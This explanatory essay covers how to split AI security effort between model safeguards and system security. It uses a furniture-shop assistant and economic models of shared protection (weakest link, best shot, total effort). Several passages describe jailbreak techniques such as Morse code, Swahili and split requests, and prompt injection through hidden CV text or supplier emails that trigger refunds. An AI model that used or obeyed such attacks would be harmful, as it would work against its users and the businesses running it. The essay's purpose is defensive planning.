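# Dividing AI safety effort between model safeguards and the security of the surrounding system

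## The two kinds of protection and the harms they address

An AI product, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, consists of a model and the ordinary software and services around it: a website or app, databases, passwords, cloud servers and outside vendors' services. The model is a program whose behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by a large international group of researchers, uses the word "system" only for the whole combination.

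An attacker can write text that makes the model misbehave, or bypass the model and read the database in the surrounding system. Companies pay for protection against both, but engineers and money are limited, so work on one usually leaves less time for the other. It is hard to discuss how to divide that time without first defining what each kind of protection covers.

### Where the line runs

A model-level safeguard makes the model refuse harmful requests or resist attacks, or blocks its inputs and outputs because of their content. In safety training, the most familiar kind, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the weights so that well-rated answers become more likely. In robustness training, the developer collects inputs that have made the model misbehave and trains it to handle them properly. This works only against kinds of attack that somebody has already found, which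 is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a cat-and-mouse game between developers and attackers. A third kind of safeguard, the classifier, is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that scores a message or reply and blocks it if the score is bad.

Surrounding system security protects everything else the product depends on: servers, databases, credentials, the stored weights, interfaces, integrations and vendors. Any online business has to do most of this work. A database left open to the public, a leaked key or a missing login check is a conventional flaw, meaning it would also be a weakness in ordinary software.

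Two cases sit awkwardly on this line. A content classifier often runs on its own server, so by location it looks like part of the system. It counts as model-level all the same, because it works by judging content, and it fails the way a model fails: somebody finds a wording that scores as harmless. (The server underneath it still needs patching, and the patching is system work.)

The other awkward case concerns agents, which are models that can act through tools, such as by running commands or sending payments. An agent usually has a sandbox, which limits the files and networks its commands can reach, and a set of permissions, which determine the actions it may take. Both restrain the model, but they count as system security because they apply no matter what the model writes. A rule against refunds above $50, for example, holds even if someone persuades the model to request a larger one.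 *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a description of the software that runs a model as an agent, treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, among others, argues on the same basis that designers should treat the model as untrusted, the way an operating system treats an unknown program. A component outside the model, called the reference monitor, would then check each action against a written policy before it runs. The paper acknowledges that a robust model reduces the load on these defenses, but argues against relying on the model alone for security.

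Most remaining cases can be classified by whether the measure works by judging what a text means. A monitor that scans the model's written reasoning for suspicious plans does this, so it is model-level. Identity checks, spending caps and a manager's sign-off on large refunds depend on who is asking or what the action is, so they are system-level. By this test, if a company replaces a fixed permission rule with a second model that reads each proposed action and guesses whether it is acceptable, it has swapped a system-level protection for a model-level one, even though the diagram of the product looks the same.

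Other writers draw the line elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups content filters with sandboxing because both operate after training. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) has three groups: training at the model level, monitoring and access restrictions at the system level, and security against theft. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, sorts defenses by function, such as preventing, detecting or containing an attack. These divisions are sensible for other purposes, but the content line is better suited to spending decisions because measures on the same side tend to share a weakness and need the same specialists.

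### A customer-service assistant, step by step

Suppose a furniture shop runs an assistant on its website, using a model it rents over the internet from an AI developer. The shop's server identifies itself to the developer with an API key, a secret string that lets anyone who has it use the model on the shop's account.

A customer logs in and asks where her sofa is. The shop's web server checks the login, which is system security. A classifier scores the message and would block a request for bomb instructions, which is a model-level safeguard. Connecting software then combines the shop's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the returns policy and the customer's order record into the full text that the model receives. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, shows the same parts in its reference diagram of such products, with the model and its connecting software on one side and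 data sources and outside applications on the other. A rule on the database determines whose records this query can fetch. This is also system security, and it is important because the model can repeat anything in the text it receives.

The shop's server sends the text and the key to the developer, where the model writes its reply. Safety training takes effect here. Securing the machines that store the weights is also system security, but that is the developer's responsibility, and the shop plays no part in it. Suppose the sofa is late and the model's output contains a request for a $40 refund. The shop's permission layer calls the payment service only after checking that the order belongs to this customer and that the sum is under the limit. An output classifier scores the message to the customer before it appears on her screen. Finally, the shop files the conversation with a vendor that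 runs its support tickets, which leaves a copy on a computer that neither the shop nor the AI developer controls.

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should withhold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples such as writing the request in Morse code or Swahili, or splitting a dangerous task into pieces that each look harmless. According to the report, many leading models now resist most of these, though people keep finding new ones.

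Prompt injection, by contrast, consists of instructions hidden in material a model reads, meant to turn it against its user. They usually come from somebody outside the conversation. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. At the furniture shop, a product review or a supplier's email could carry similar text. The attack works because a language model receives everything as one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and nothing in that process separates instructions from other material. A well-built database program keeps commands and data apart, so nothing a customer types into a form can become a command. Because models lack this separation, David C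 doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem, and recommends fixed limits, outside the model, on what the product can do.

NIST also uses "prompt injection" for attacks by the user, which it calls "direct" prompt injection, so a published figure for prompt injection may include attacks that others would call jailbreaks.

In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) separate conventional vulnerabilities from AI-based ones and point out that each can lead to the other. If the shop's help pages accept edits from anyone, which is a conventional flaw, an attacker can plant instructions there and the model will receive them with every customer's question. Conversely, if the model has broad rights over the database, an attacker can use a cleverly worded message to cause an ordinary data breach.

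### Five harms

The attacks on the shop and its suppliers can lead to five different harms, and the two kinds of protection address them very unevenly.

| Harm | How it could happen | Model-level safeguards | Surrounding system security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of stored data | A stranger opens the ticket vendor's database | No effect, unless the data leaks through the model's replies | Main protection |
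| Theft of paid use | A thief finds the shop's API key in public code | Almost no effect | Main protection: key storage, spending caps, quick cancellation |
| Dangerous help given to a user | A customer jailbreaks the assistant | Main protection | Some help: identity checks, usage limits, account bans |
| Theft of weights | An intruder copies the files from the developer's servers | No effect | The only protection |
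| Hijacking of an agent | Hidden text in a supplier's email sets off refunds | Lower the chance | Limits the damage |

Stored data can leak directly from the database or through the assistant. The model's quality has no effect on leaks directly from the database. If a customer tries to coax the assistant into revealing someone else's order, training and classifiers can help, but a database rule that blocks access to other customers' orders prevents the leak more reliably and with less effort.

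A visitor who gets the sofa assistant to write his homework commits a mild form of theft of paid use, and a classifier that blocks off-topic requests will catch much of this. If the classifier runs on the shop's server, it won't catch any requests made with a stolen key, because those go straight to the developer. The model's safety training still applies to them, so a stolen key alone does not give the thief access to dangerous help. Stolen weights are worse in this respect, because the thief can retrain the model until it no longer refuses.

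For dangerous help, the position is nearly reversed. Without safeguards in the model or the classifiers, the assistant would explain how to make a poison even if the shop's servers were perfectly secure. System measures can help when a developer can choose its users. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes giving only vetted groups access to models with dangerous capabilities, but a shop that serves the public can't restrict access this way.

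The harms in the table differ enormously in size. A leaked file of sofa complaints and real assistance with a pathogen each take up one row, so system security's lead of three rows to one, with one tie, doesn't show that it matters more overall.

NIST instead sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, into availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Agent hijacking falls under integrity, dangerous help under misuse, and both stolen customer records and stolen weights under privacy. This section separates records from weights because different companies hold them and different people can protect them. Theft of paid use does not clearly fit any NIST category, probably because it is closer to ordinary fraud than to an attack on machine learning. The five harms discussed here do not include outages, which NIST covers under availability.

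### How "AI security" came to include the servers

A decade ago, the phrase "AI security" would not have covered most of that table. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a field-wide agenda, traces the change. Early work dealt mainly with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier mislabels them, and with data poisoning, which means planting bad examples in training data. In real cases of poisoning that NIST records from that period, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, and at about the same time attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail in an attempt to retrain its spam filter. This research assumed that the model was a small part with a narrow job inside a larger program, and that other people were responsible for securing that program.

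Gekker and colleagues trace the shift to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Once a single general model could write code and handle customers, its weights became worth stealing, and once models could act, they had to be contained. The agenda therefore defines AI security to include protecting weights, setting technical standards, using AI in cyber defense, and using information security techniques to contain agents that may be hostile. For agents, it calls for "architectural and institutional controls, not just model-level safeguards". None of its eighteen priority areas focuses on making models better at refusing or resisting. This is some evidence of where specialists see gaps, but it also reflects whom the organizers invited, since most of the fourteen people at the workshop behind the rankings came from cybersecurity.

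The terms "safety" and "security" do not match the division between model and system. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) proposes to separate them by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. Under that definition, training a model to resist jailbreaks is security work at the model level, while a sandbox that keeps a confused agent from deleting the wrong folder is safety work at the system level. Setting separate budgets for safety and security therefore does not determine how much a company spends on the model and how much on everything else.

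### Marginal return

Expected harm is the chance of each bad event multiplied by the damage it would do, added up over all the events. The marginal return of a protection is the reduction in expected harm from the next unit of effort. H(m, s) is the expected harm when a company has put m units of effort into the model and s into the surrounding system. One more unit on the model reduces expected harm by H(m, s) − H(m + 1, s), and one more unit on the system reduces it by H(m, s) − H(m, s + 1). The next unit should go wherever the reduction is larger.

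The kind of protection that matters more is the one whose complete removal would do more harm, but it isn't always the one that most needs the next month of work. Suppose that switching off every model-level safeguard would add $500,000 a year to the furniture shop's expected losses, and dropping every system protection would add $300,000. Model safeguards matter more to this shop. But its staff have been tuning the classifiers for two years, and another month of that would save perhaps $2,000 a year, while a month spent securing an old test server that nobody has looked at, and that holds a copy of the customer table, would save $40,000. The month should go to the server. Once the server is safe, the figures change, and the following month may well be better spent on the classifiers.

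Gekker and colleagues ran into the same divergence with real experts. They asked workshop participants to rate the importance of each candidate project, asked seven other specialists to rate the effort it would take, and counted the serious efforts already under way. Their cost-effectiveness score is

average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The "+ 1" stands for the new project, which the formula assumes will contribute the same share as each existing one. A national strategy to deter foreign theft of AI scored highest for importance, at 46.89, but only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. A free online hub of security tools and guidance scored highest for cost-effectiveness, at 2.29, which is nearly thirteen times the strategy's score. Its importance score was only 8.75, less than a fifth of the strategy's. The scores imply a denominator of about 260 for the strategy and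 about 4 for the hub, so nearly all of the reversal comes from difficulty and crowding.

The exact figures deserve little weight. The panels were small, and the top rating on a five-point scale counted for 100 points while the next one down counted for only 10. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for a company that sells security testing, and specifications for such testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The two rankings sometimes agree. Methods for auditing AI companies, for example, scored well on both, with 36.83 and 1.74. The formula still measures the right sort of thing, because it lowers a project's score for difficulty and for work that others are already doing.

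It scores each project as if the others stayed the same, so it leaves out any dependence between them. Protections in a single product are seldom that independent. A month of work on the classifiers may reduce harm by the same amount whatever state the servers are in, or it may not reduce harm until someone fixes the servers.

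## Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Economists have studied this sort of dependence since the 1980s, though mostly in settings where several people each decide how much to spend on a protection they share. For example, a sea wall protects everyone behind it, including those who didn't help build it. The standard theory of such public goods assumed that the amount of protection was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it could instead equal the smallest contribution, or the largest, and that people would free ride more in some cases than in others.

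Hirshleifer illustrated the case where the smallest contribution counts with an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia, as Brooks recounts in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and once the sea rises above the lowest dyke, the whole island floods. The largest contribution counts when a single prize matters to the whole community and anyone might win it.

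*System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applied these ideas to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. Its three cases are total effort, weakest link and best shot.

### The set-up

Two parties put in efforts x1 and x2. A rule, F, combines the efforts into a single level of protection:

- total effort: F = x1 + x2
- weakest link: F = min(x1, x2)
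- best shot: F = max(x1, x2)

P(F), the probability that the system works, rises with F, but each further unit of protection adds less than the one before. A party gains v if the system works and loses c for each unit of its own effort x, so its expected payoff is P(F)v − cx.

Suppose the furniture shop and the AI developer whose model it rents each gain 10 if the system works. A unit of effort costs the developer 1 and the shop 2, because the shop has to hire specialists. With F units of protection, the system works with probability P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), which is 0 with no protection, 0.63 with one unit and 0.86 with two.

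An equilibrium (or Nash equilibrium) is a pair of efforts where neither party would gain by changing only its own effort. The social optimum is the pair that maximizes the sum of the two payoffs. If the two pairs differ, the parties, left to themselves, produce too little protection or produce it in the wrong way.

### Total effort

Suppose the shop and the developer both test the assistant for jailbreaks, and every hour of testing helps equally, whoever does it. One more unit of effort raises the probability of success by P′(F), the slope of P, which is worth v × P′(F) to the party doing the work. That party carries on until this equals its cost:

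v × P′(F) = c.

In the example P′(F) = e^(−F), so each party wants the total to reach ln(v/c), which is ln 10, or 2.30, for the developer and ln 5, or 1.61, for the shop. The developer puts in 2.30. This is more than the total the shop wants, so the shop does no testing, and reliability is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90.

No other split is stable. If the shop did 1.61 units, the developer would add 0.69 to reach its own target. The total would then exceed the shop's target, so the shop would cut back and the developer would fill the gap until the shop was doing nothing. In Varian's general result (Fact 1), the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, v/c, determines reliability under total effort, and everyone else free rides.

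At the social optimum, the developer still does all the work because its effort costs less, but the benefit of each unit now includes both parties' gains. The condition becomes 20e^(−F) = 1, which gives F = 3.00 and a reliability of 0.95. The extra 0.69 units would cost the developer 0.69 and bring each party 0.50. Together the parties would gain 0.31, but the developer would lose 0.19, so it stops at a reliability of 0.90.

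According to Fact 3, the parties in a total effort system always do too little work in equilibrium, and sometimes the wrong party does it. If the shop's gain from success were 30 instead of 10, its benefit-cost ratio would be 15 against the developer's 10. The shop would then do all the testing, at twice the developer's cost.

The extreme free riding depends partly on the assumption that every unit of effort costs the same. If each extra unit cost a party more as its staff ran out of time, the developer might stop earlier and the shop might do some testing of its own. The assumption also ignores fixed costs, such as the cost of setting up a testing team, as Azouvi and Hicks (2022) note in *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability*, which extends Varian's equations to networks without a central owner.

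### Weakest link

Now suppose that both companies keep copies of the same customer conversations, and that a thief needs only one copy. Effort beyond the other company's level is wasted, so each company matches the other's effort up to its own target. Any level from 0 to 1.61 is an equilibrium if both companies choose it. This includes zero effort, since protecting one copy achieves nothing if the other is unprotected.

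In the best of these equilibria, both parties exert an effort of 1.61, the shop's target, and reliability is 0.80. Under weakest link, therefore, the party with the lowest benefit-cost ratio determines reliability (Fact 2).

At the optimum the efforts are still equal, and each unit of protection requires a unit from both parties, at a combined cost of 3. So 20e^(−x) = 3, each party puts in 1.90, and reliability is 0.85. Raising reliability from 0.80 to 0.85 would cost the shop another 0.58 for a gain of 0.50, so it refuses. The developer would willingly spend 0.29 for the same gain, but it can't raise the minimum alone. If it paid the shop 0.10 to raise its effort too, both would be better off.

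The gap is five percentage points in both cases, but it is less serious under weakest link. The system fails a third more often than it should under weakest link (0.20 against 0.15) and twice as often as it should under total effort (0.10 against 0.05). This fits Hirshleifer's finding that the shortage of protection tends to be milder under weakest link. A party that slacks lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, so it gains nothing by free riding.

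The gap disappears when the parties are identical, however many there are (Fact 7). If effort cost the shop 1 as well, the best equilibrium and the optimum would both be 0.90.

Even when the parties cooperate perfectly, the best achievable reliability is always lower under weakest link than under total effort (Varian's Fact 4), because every party has to put in more effort for each improvement. In this example, the figures are 0.85 and 0.95 respectively.

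### Adding more parties

Suppose the vendor that runs the shop's support tickets joins as a third party. It also gains 10 if the system works, but its effort costs 4 per unit. Under total effort, nothing changes because the developer was already doing all the work. Under weakest link, the best equilibrium falls from 0.80 to 0.60. A newcomer with a cost of 0.5 per unit would instead raise total-effort reliability from 0.90 to 0.95 and leave the best weakest-link equilibrium at 0.80.

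Fact 5 generalizes this. As parties with varying costs join, systems tend to become more reliable under total effort and less reliable under weakest link, because a larger group is likely to have a lower minimum cost and a higher maximum cost.

Identical newcomers don't have this effect. If everyone's cost is 1, total-effort reliability stays at 0.90 in equilibrium however many join, while the optimum rises from 0.95 with two parties to 0.99 with ten because more people benefit from the same work (Fact 6). So adding testers to a shared project may add no testing unless somebody gives them a reason to test.

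### Best shot

Finally, suppose that the developer and the shop each run a filter on incoming messages, and that the weaker filter catches nothing that the stronger one misses, so only the larger effort counts. The optimum is the same as under total effort, with the developer working alone and a reliability of 0.95.

Varian treats the equilibrium as the same too, with only the party with the higher benefit-cost ratio contributing. The developer puts in 2.30 units of effort, the shop does nothing, and reliability is 0.90. But the example has a second equilibrium. If the shop has already built a filter with 1.61 units of effort, the developer gets a payoff of 8.00 for doing nothing. It can't add to the shop's filter and would have to build a better one from scratch, which would leave it with 9.00 − 2.30 = 6.70. So the developer does nothing, and reliability stays at 0.80 even though the shop's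 effort costs more.

*Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) shows that this is typical. Best-shot games have one equilibrium for each party whose effort alone would be enough to keep the others from contributing. This also helps explain why Hirshleifer found that the shortage of protection was worst under best shot.

| Case | Efforts in equilibrium | Reliability | Efforts at the optimum | Reliability |
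|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Developer 2.30, shop 0 | 0.90 | Developer 3.00, shop 0 | 0.95 |
| Weakest link | Both 1.61 at best, both 0 at worst | 0.80 at best | Both 1.90 | 0.85 |
| Best shot | Developer 2.30 alone, or shop 1.61 alone | 0.90 or 0.80 | Developer 3.00, shop 0 | 0.95 |

### Do people reach the best weakest-link equilibrium?

The figure of 0.80 for weakest link assumes that the parties reach the best of a range of equilibria. Varian considers this the likely outcome because everyone prefers it to the others. Hirshleifer (1985), a correction to the original paper, also puts the equilibrium at the top of the range.

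Laboratory groups often end up at the lowest effort level. The classic experiment is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. *When and Why?*, a survey by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), describes how groups of 14 to 16 people each chose an effort from 1 to 7. A person's payoff rose by 0.20 for each step in the lowest effort anyone had chosen, and fell by 0.10 for each step in their own. Each person earned 1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 0.70 if everyone chose 1. Somebody who chose 7 while another person chose 1 earned only 0.10.

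The groups played ten rounds, learning only their payoffs after each, and their effort quickly fell to the lowest level. In some sessions the experimenters then removed the penalty for exceeding the minimum, and people soon moved to high effort. When the experimenters restored the penalty, effort fell again. Several other teams reproduced the decline, some with groups as small as six.

Free riding is a poor explanation for these low choices, because nobody in the game benefits from another person's effort while withholding their own. People choose low numbers because they fear that somebody else will, and in a group of fifteen somebody usually does. Pairs who played together repeatedly reached the highest number, but players whose partners kept changing did not.

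The order of play also seems to matter, because a player who can see what the previous player contributed has less reason to fear that their own contribution will be wasted. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people move one after another and found the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot, as theory predicts.

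Devetag and Ortmann conclude that these failures are probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. In later experiments, groups did better when people could announce their intentions, see what others had chosen or practice for longer. Groups also did better when the payoff for success was higher, and when they started small, were already cooperating before they grew, and added new members slowly and told them the group's history. Real organizations have many of these advantages.

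This optimism seems only half justified for companies that share a secret. They can talk, but a vendor can promise to take security seriously without doing the work, and its customers can seldom see how much it does. They also don't know what the work costs the vendor. Barbieri and Malueg show in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that when parties know only their own costs, even the best weakest-link equilibrium is inefficient. A shop with one long-standing vendor probably resembles the fixed pairs, while a developer with forty vendors that have never heard of each other is closer to the groups of fifteen.

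AI models playing a similar game have done better than people. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight language models in groups of ten, with efforts from 0 to 10. Play was close to the social optimum 64% of the time, which made this the easiest of the paper's six games. Human groups typically settle at an effort of about 3 or 4, according to the paper. The result is of limited use here because people still set most security budgets and the game may well have been described in the models' training data.

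### Applying the cases to AI

Azouvi and Hicks describe a common way to apply these three cases to ordinary software. A program's correctness depends on its weakest link, the developer who introduces the bugs. Finding vulnerabilities depends on the testers' total effort, and the design depends on the architect's best shot. AI products have counterparts to all three, though none fits exactly.

Testing one AI model for jailbreaks is fairly close to total effort. An outside tester who reports a weakness helps every company that uses the model, so each company is tempted to leave the testing to the others. But the value of an hour of testing depends on who does it. Two testers who both try writing requests in Morse code find only one jailbreak between them, while a tester who speaks Swahili may find one that those two would miss in a thousand more hours. The shop also knows things about its own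 refund rules that the developer's testers don't, so it has to do some of the testing itself.

Jailbreaks have to be fixed as well as found, so more testing achieves little if testers already report weaknesses faster than the developer can retrain the model or adjust its classifiers. Finding and fixing together are then a weakest-link problem, even though finding alone is a total-effort problem.

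A secret shared by several organizations is the natural weakest-link case. If the shop, its web agency and its ticket vendor all have the same API key, a thief who gets it from any one of them can use the shop's account, however well the other two protect their copies.

Brooks objects to the Anarchia example because a resident who wants more protection than the neighbors do can build a dyke around their whole plot. When two residents split a square island in half, each has a coastline two sides long. Enclosing one half takes three sides of dyke instead of two, but the neighbor's low dyke then doesn't matter. The shop can do something similar by giving each partner a separate key with its own spending cap, or by sending the ticket vendor only the part of each conversation it needs. This costs more to run, but a breach at one partner then exposes only what that partner holds. When this separation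 is cheap, it may well be a better investment than trying to improve every partner's security.

The minimum is also too simple a rule for theft, because thieves don't always find the least protected copy. Suppose two holders each have an 80% chance of keeping their copy safe, independently of each other. The secret then survives with a probability of 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, which is below the minimum of 0.80. If one holder improves to 90%, the probability rises to 0.72, although the weakest link is still at 80%.

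Filters fit best shot only when the weaker ones catch no attacks that the strongest one misses. This is plausible if a company buys two classifiers trained on much the same examples. If one catches 90% of attacks and the other 80%, the pair catches 98% when their mistakes are independent, but only 90% when the second catches nothing the first misses. A redundant filter may also block legitimate customers whom the first would have let through. Best shot probably fits research better. If several laboratories look for a training method that stops a certain kind of jailbreak, and one finds and publishes it, the others' unsuccessful attempts add little.

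Model-level safeguards can be a weakest-link problem, and system security can be a total-effort one. If several companies host the same openly available model, each with its own classifiers, somebody who wants help with a weapon can try them all and use the one with the poorest classifiers. On the system side, when many volunteers inspect one piece of shared open-source code, its security depends on their total effort. A better test than whether a defence belongs to the model or the system is to imagine that one party doubles its effort while everyone else's stays the same. Under total effort the system always becomes safer. Under weakest link it becomes safer only if that party was the weakest, and under best shot only if that party ends up as the strongest.

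### The weaker link

Many real cases, including the two holders with independent risks, lie between total effort and weakest link. In 1993 the economist Richard Cornes proposed an intermediate rule, now known as the "weaker link". *Introductions of Invasive Species* (Burnett, 2006) applies it to keeping out invasive species and describes its main feature, which is that effort above the lowest level still helps, but by less and less.

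Cornes and Hartley write the rule, in its simplest form, as

F = (x1^ρ + x2^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ is a number that sets how much the lower effort dominates. With ρ = 1 this is the plain sum, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Take ρ = −1 and efforts of 1 and 3, which give F = 0.75. One more unit from the weaker party raises F to 1.20, while one more from the stronger party raises it only to 0.80.

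Hirshleifer's 1985 correction contains a simpler rule of the same kind. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and weights them, with the smallest counting most. Equal weights give the total-effort rule, and putting all the weight on the smallest contribution gives the weakest-link rule.

Cornes and Hartley show that even a small departure from the strict minimum reduces the range of equilibria to one, which is generally worse than the best weakest-link equilibrium when the parties are identical. Under the strict rule, if all parties exert the same effort and one reduces its own, everyone's protection, including that party's, falls by the full amount. This gives each party a reason to maintain its effort. Under a rule that only approximates the minimum, each party's last unit of effort raises the result by only a fraction of a unit, and these fractions add up to one across the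 parties. Each party therefore has less reason to supply that last unit.

For the shop and the developer, the two conditions are 10e^(−F) × (developer's fraction) = 1 and 10e^(−F) × (shop's fraction) = 2. Adding them gives 10e^(−F) = 3, so reliability is 0.70, compared with 0.80 in the best weakest-link equilibrium and 0.85 at the optimum. (Both doing nothing is still an equilibrium, but any other starting point leads away from it.)

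More parties make this worse. In one of Cornes and Hartley's examples, identical people would each spend half their income on protection in the best weakest-link equilibrium. Under the nearly strict rule, they each spend a third if there are two of them and a tenth if there are nine. The fear seen in the laboratory and the small return each holder gets on its own work are therefore two separate reasons to expect poor protection of a widely shared secret.

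A party that cares more than the others, or can work more cheaply, may therefore get more for its money by helping the weakest holder than by adding to its own defenses. The developer's payment of 0.10 to the shop was a small example. Contracts, fines and liability rules can serve the same purpose, and Varian shows how some of these should differ between the cases.

### From several parties to one budget

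These equilibria all arise when separate parties each act in their own interest. A single company dividing effort between its classifiers and its servers pays for both and sets both levels itself, so it has nobody to free ride on and no other party's low effort to fear. Its decision resembles the calculation of the social optimum, except that it counts only its own losses. If the two protections combined as total effort, it would spend everything on the cheaper one, and if they combined as weakest link, it would raise both together.

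The company still has to work out which rule applies. For a classifier and a database password, that depends on whether an attacker has to get past both to cause a given harm or can cause it by getting past either one. Their protection can't be added together the way two testers' hours roughly can.

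## One budget: layers on one route and alternative routes

Suppose the owner of the furniture shop wants to keep the customer table private for the next year, and can pay for work on the assistant, the servers, or both. Suppose too that attacks arrive at a fixed rate whatever the shop does. This is a simplification, because real attackers look for a weak spot and move to it. But it lets the owner work with chances of a breach, which are easier to combine than units of effort.

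An attack route is one complete way for an attacker to cause a given harm. If a thief can get the table either by persuading the assistant to reveal it or by breaking into the old test server, the shop has to close both alternative routes. In refund fraud, by contrast, hidden text in a supplier's email causes a bogus refund only if the model follows it and the permission layer then allows the payment. The model and the permission layer are two layers on one route, so either can stop the attack.

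Reliability engineers call the two arrangements series and parallel systems. *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) applies them to attack and defense. A series system works only if every part works, as when a defender has several routes to close. A parallel system works as long as one part does, as when a single route has several layers. Security engineers often draw both in an attack tree, a method that Schneier (1999) brought to a wide audience in *Attack Trees*. An "or" branch marks alternatives, and an "and" branch marks steps that must all succeed.

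### The same two chances in each arrangement

Suppose the attacker has a 0.1 chance of getting through the model and, independently, a 0.5 chance of getting through the surrounding system.

If these are alternative routes, the table stays private only when both the model and the system hold, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Halving the model's breach chance raises this to 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. Halving the system's breach chance instead raises it to 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, a gain nine times as large. Even with a perfect model, the probability would be only 0.5, because the table would still be exposed through the server half the time.

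Part of the difference arises because halving 0.5 is a bigger cut than halving 0.1. But reducing the system's breach chance also helps more when the cuts are equal. Taking 0.05 off it raises the chance that both routes hold to 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, compared with 0.475 for the same cut to the model's. Closing one route helps only when the other holds, and the model route holds 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the system route.

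With two layers on one route, the attacker has to get past both, so the breach chance is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Halving either probability gives 0.025, so the shop should buy whichever halving is cheaper, regardless of which layer is weaker. Percentage points are a poor guide here because taking 0.05 off the model layer's 0.1 halves the breach chance, while taking 0.05 off the system layer's 0.5 only lowers it to 0.045.

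Most products combine layers on one route with alternative routes. To steal the table through the assistant, a thief might have to fool the model (a chance of 0.2) and also find a hole in the database rule (0.1), so that route succeeds with a probability of 0.02. If the thief also has a 0.3 chance of breaching the test server, the table is safe with a probability of 0.98 × 0.7 = 0.686. Halving the chance of fooling the model raises this to 0.693, while halving the chance of breaching the server raises it to 0.833. Because the assistant route already has two decent layers, strengthening it further gains little until the risk on the server is reduced.

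### Equal marginal returns

Halving a risk doesn't always take the same amount of effort, so the owner also needs to know how fast each risk falls as effort increases. Suppose the shop divides a fixed budget of effort between the model and the system. If the next unit of effort on the model would reduce expected harm by more than the last unit on the system did, the owner should move some effort from the system to the model. The marginal return on the model then falls, and the marginal return on the system rises. The owner can stop when the two are equal, because moving more effort wouldn't reduce expected harm any further.

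The one exception is that the whole budget should go to one protection if the last unit spent there would still reduce risk more than the first unit spent on the other.

For an example, let the risk through the model be 0.2e^(−0.5x) and the risk through the system 0.4e^(−y), with two units to spend. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real product. The marginal returns are the slopes of these curves:

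- model: 0.1e^(−0.5x)
- system: 0.4e^(−y)

Setting them equal, with y = 2 − x, gives x = (2 − ln 4)/1.5, or about 0.41, which leaves 1.59 for the system. The two risks are then 0.163 and 0.082, which sum to about 0.245. The sum would be 0.474 if everything went into the model and 0.254 if everything went into the system.

So the owner of this shop could skip the calculation and spend the whole budget on the servers with very little loss, but spending it all on the model would nearly double the risk.

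The first 1.39 units should all go to the system, which lowers its marginal return from 0.4 to 0.1, the model's starting return. After that, two-thirds of every further unit should go to the model, because its risk falls half as fast and it therefore needs twice the spending to keep the two marginal returns equal. An organization that has already spent 1.39 units on the system should therefore put most of its remaining money into the model, even though the system ends up with four-fifths of the two units.

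Adding the risks slightly overstates the danger if losing the same table twice is no worse than losing it once. Using the exact chance of at least one breach moves the best split only to about 0.46 and 1.54.

For any risks of the form a·e^(−jx) and b·e^(−ky) and a budget B, the best x is

[kB + ln(aj / bk)] / (j + k),

or zero if this is negative, or B if it comes out above B. The answer can turn right round when the parameters change.

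| Change to the example | Effort on the model | Effort on the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 1.59 |
| Model's starting risk is 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 0.87 | 1.13 |
| System's starting risk is 0.1 instead of 0.4 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Model's risk falls at a rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 |
| A breach through the model does ten times the damage | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| Budget is 10 instead of 2 | 5.74 | 4.26 |

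The third row could describe a company whose servers are already well secured. In the fourth, work on the model barely slows attackers down, and measuring how much effort a jailbreak takes would help show whether this is so. In the fifth, the two breaches lead to different harms, such as a leaked order history and help with a weapon. A shop and an AI developer could agree on every probability and still divide their budgets in opposite ways because of this difference in harm alone.

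If the same two curves describe layers on one route, the breach chance is their product, 0.08e^(−0.5x − y). Each unit of effort then reduces the breach chance more if it goes to the system, whatever the starting risks, so the whole budget should go there. That leaves a breach chance of 0.011, against 0.029 if it all goes to the model. The efforts add up in the exponent, so this is Varian's total-effort case, with the system's units counting double. In practice, the easy fixes run out, and each halving of a layer's risk tends to take more effort than the one before. The budget should then be split between the layers so that one more unit would cut either layer's risk by the same percentage.

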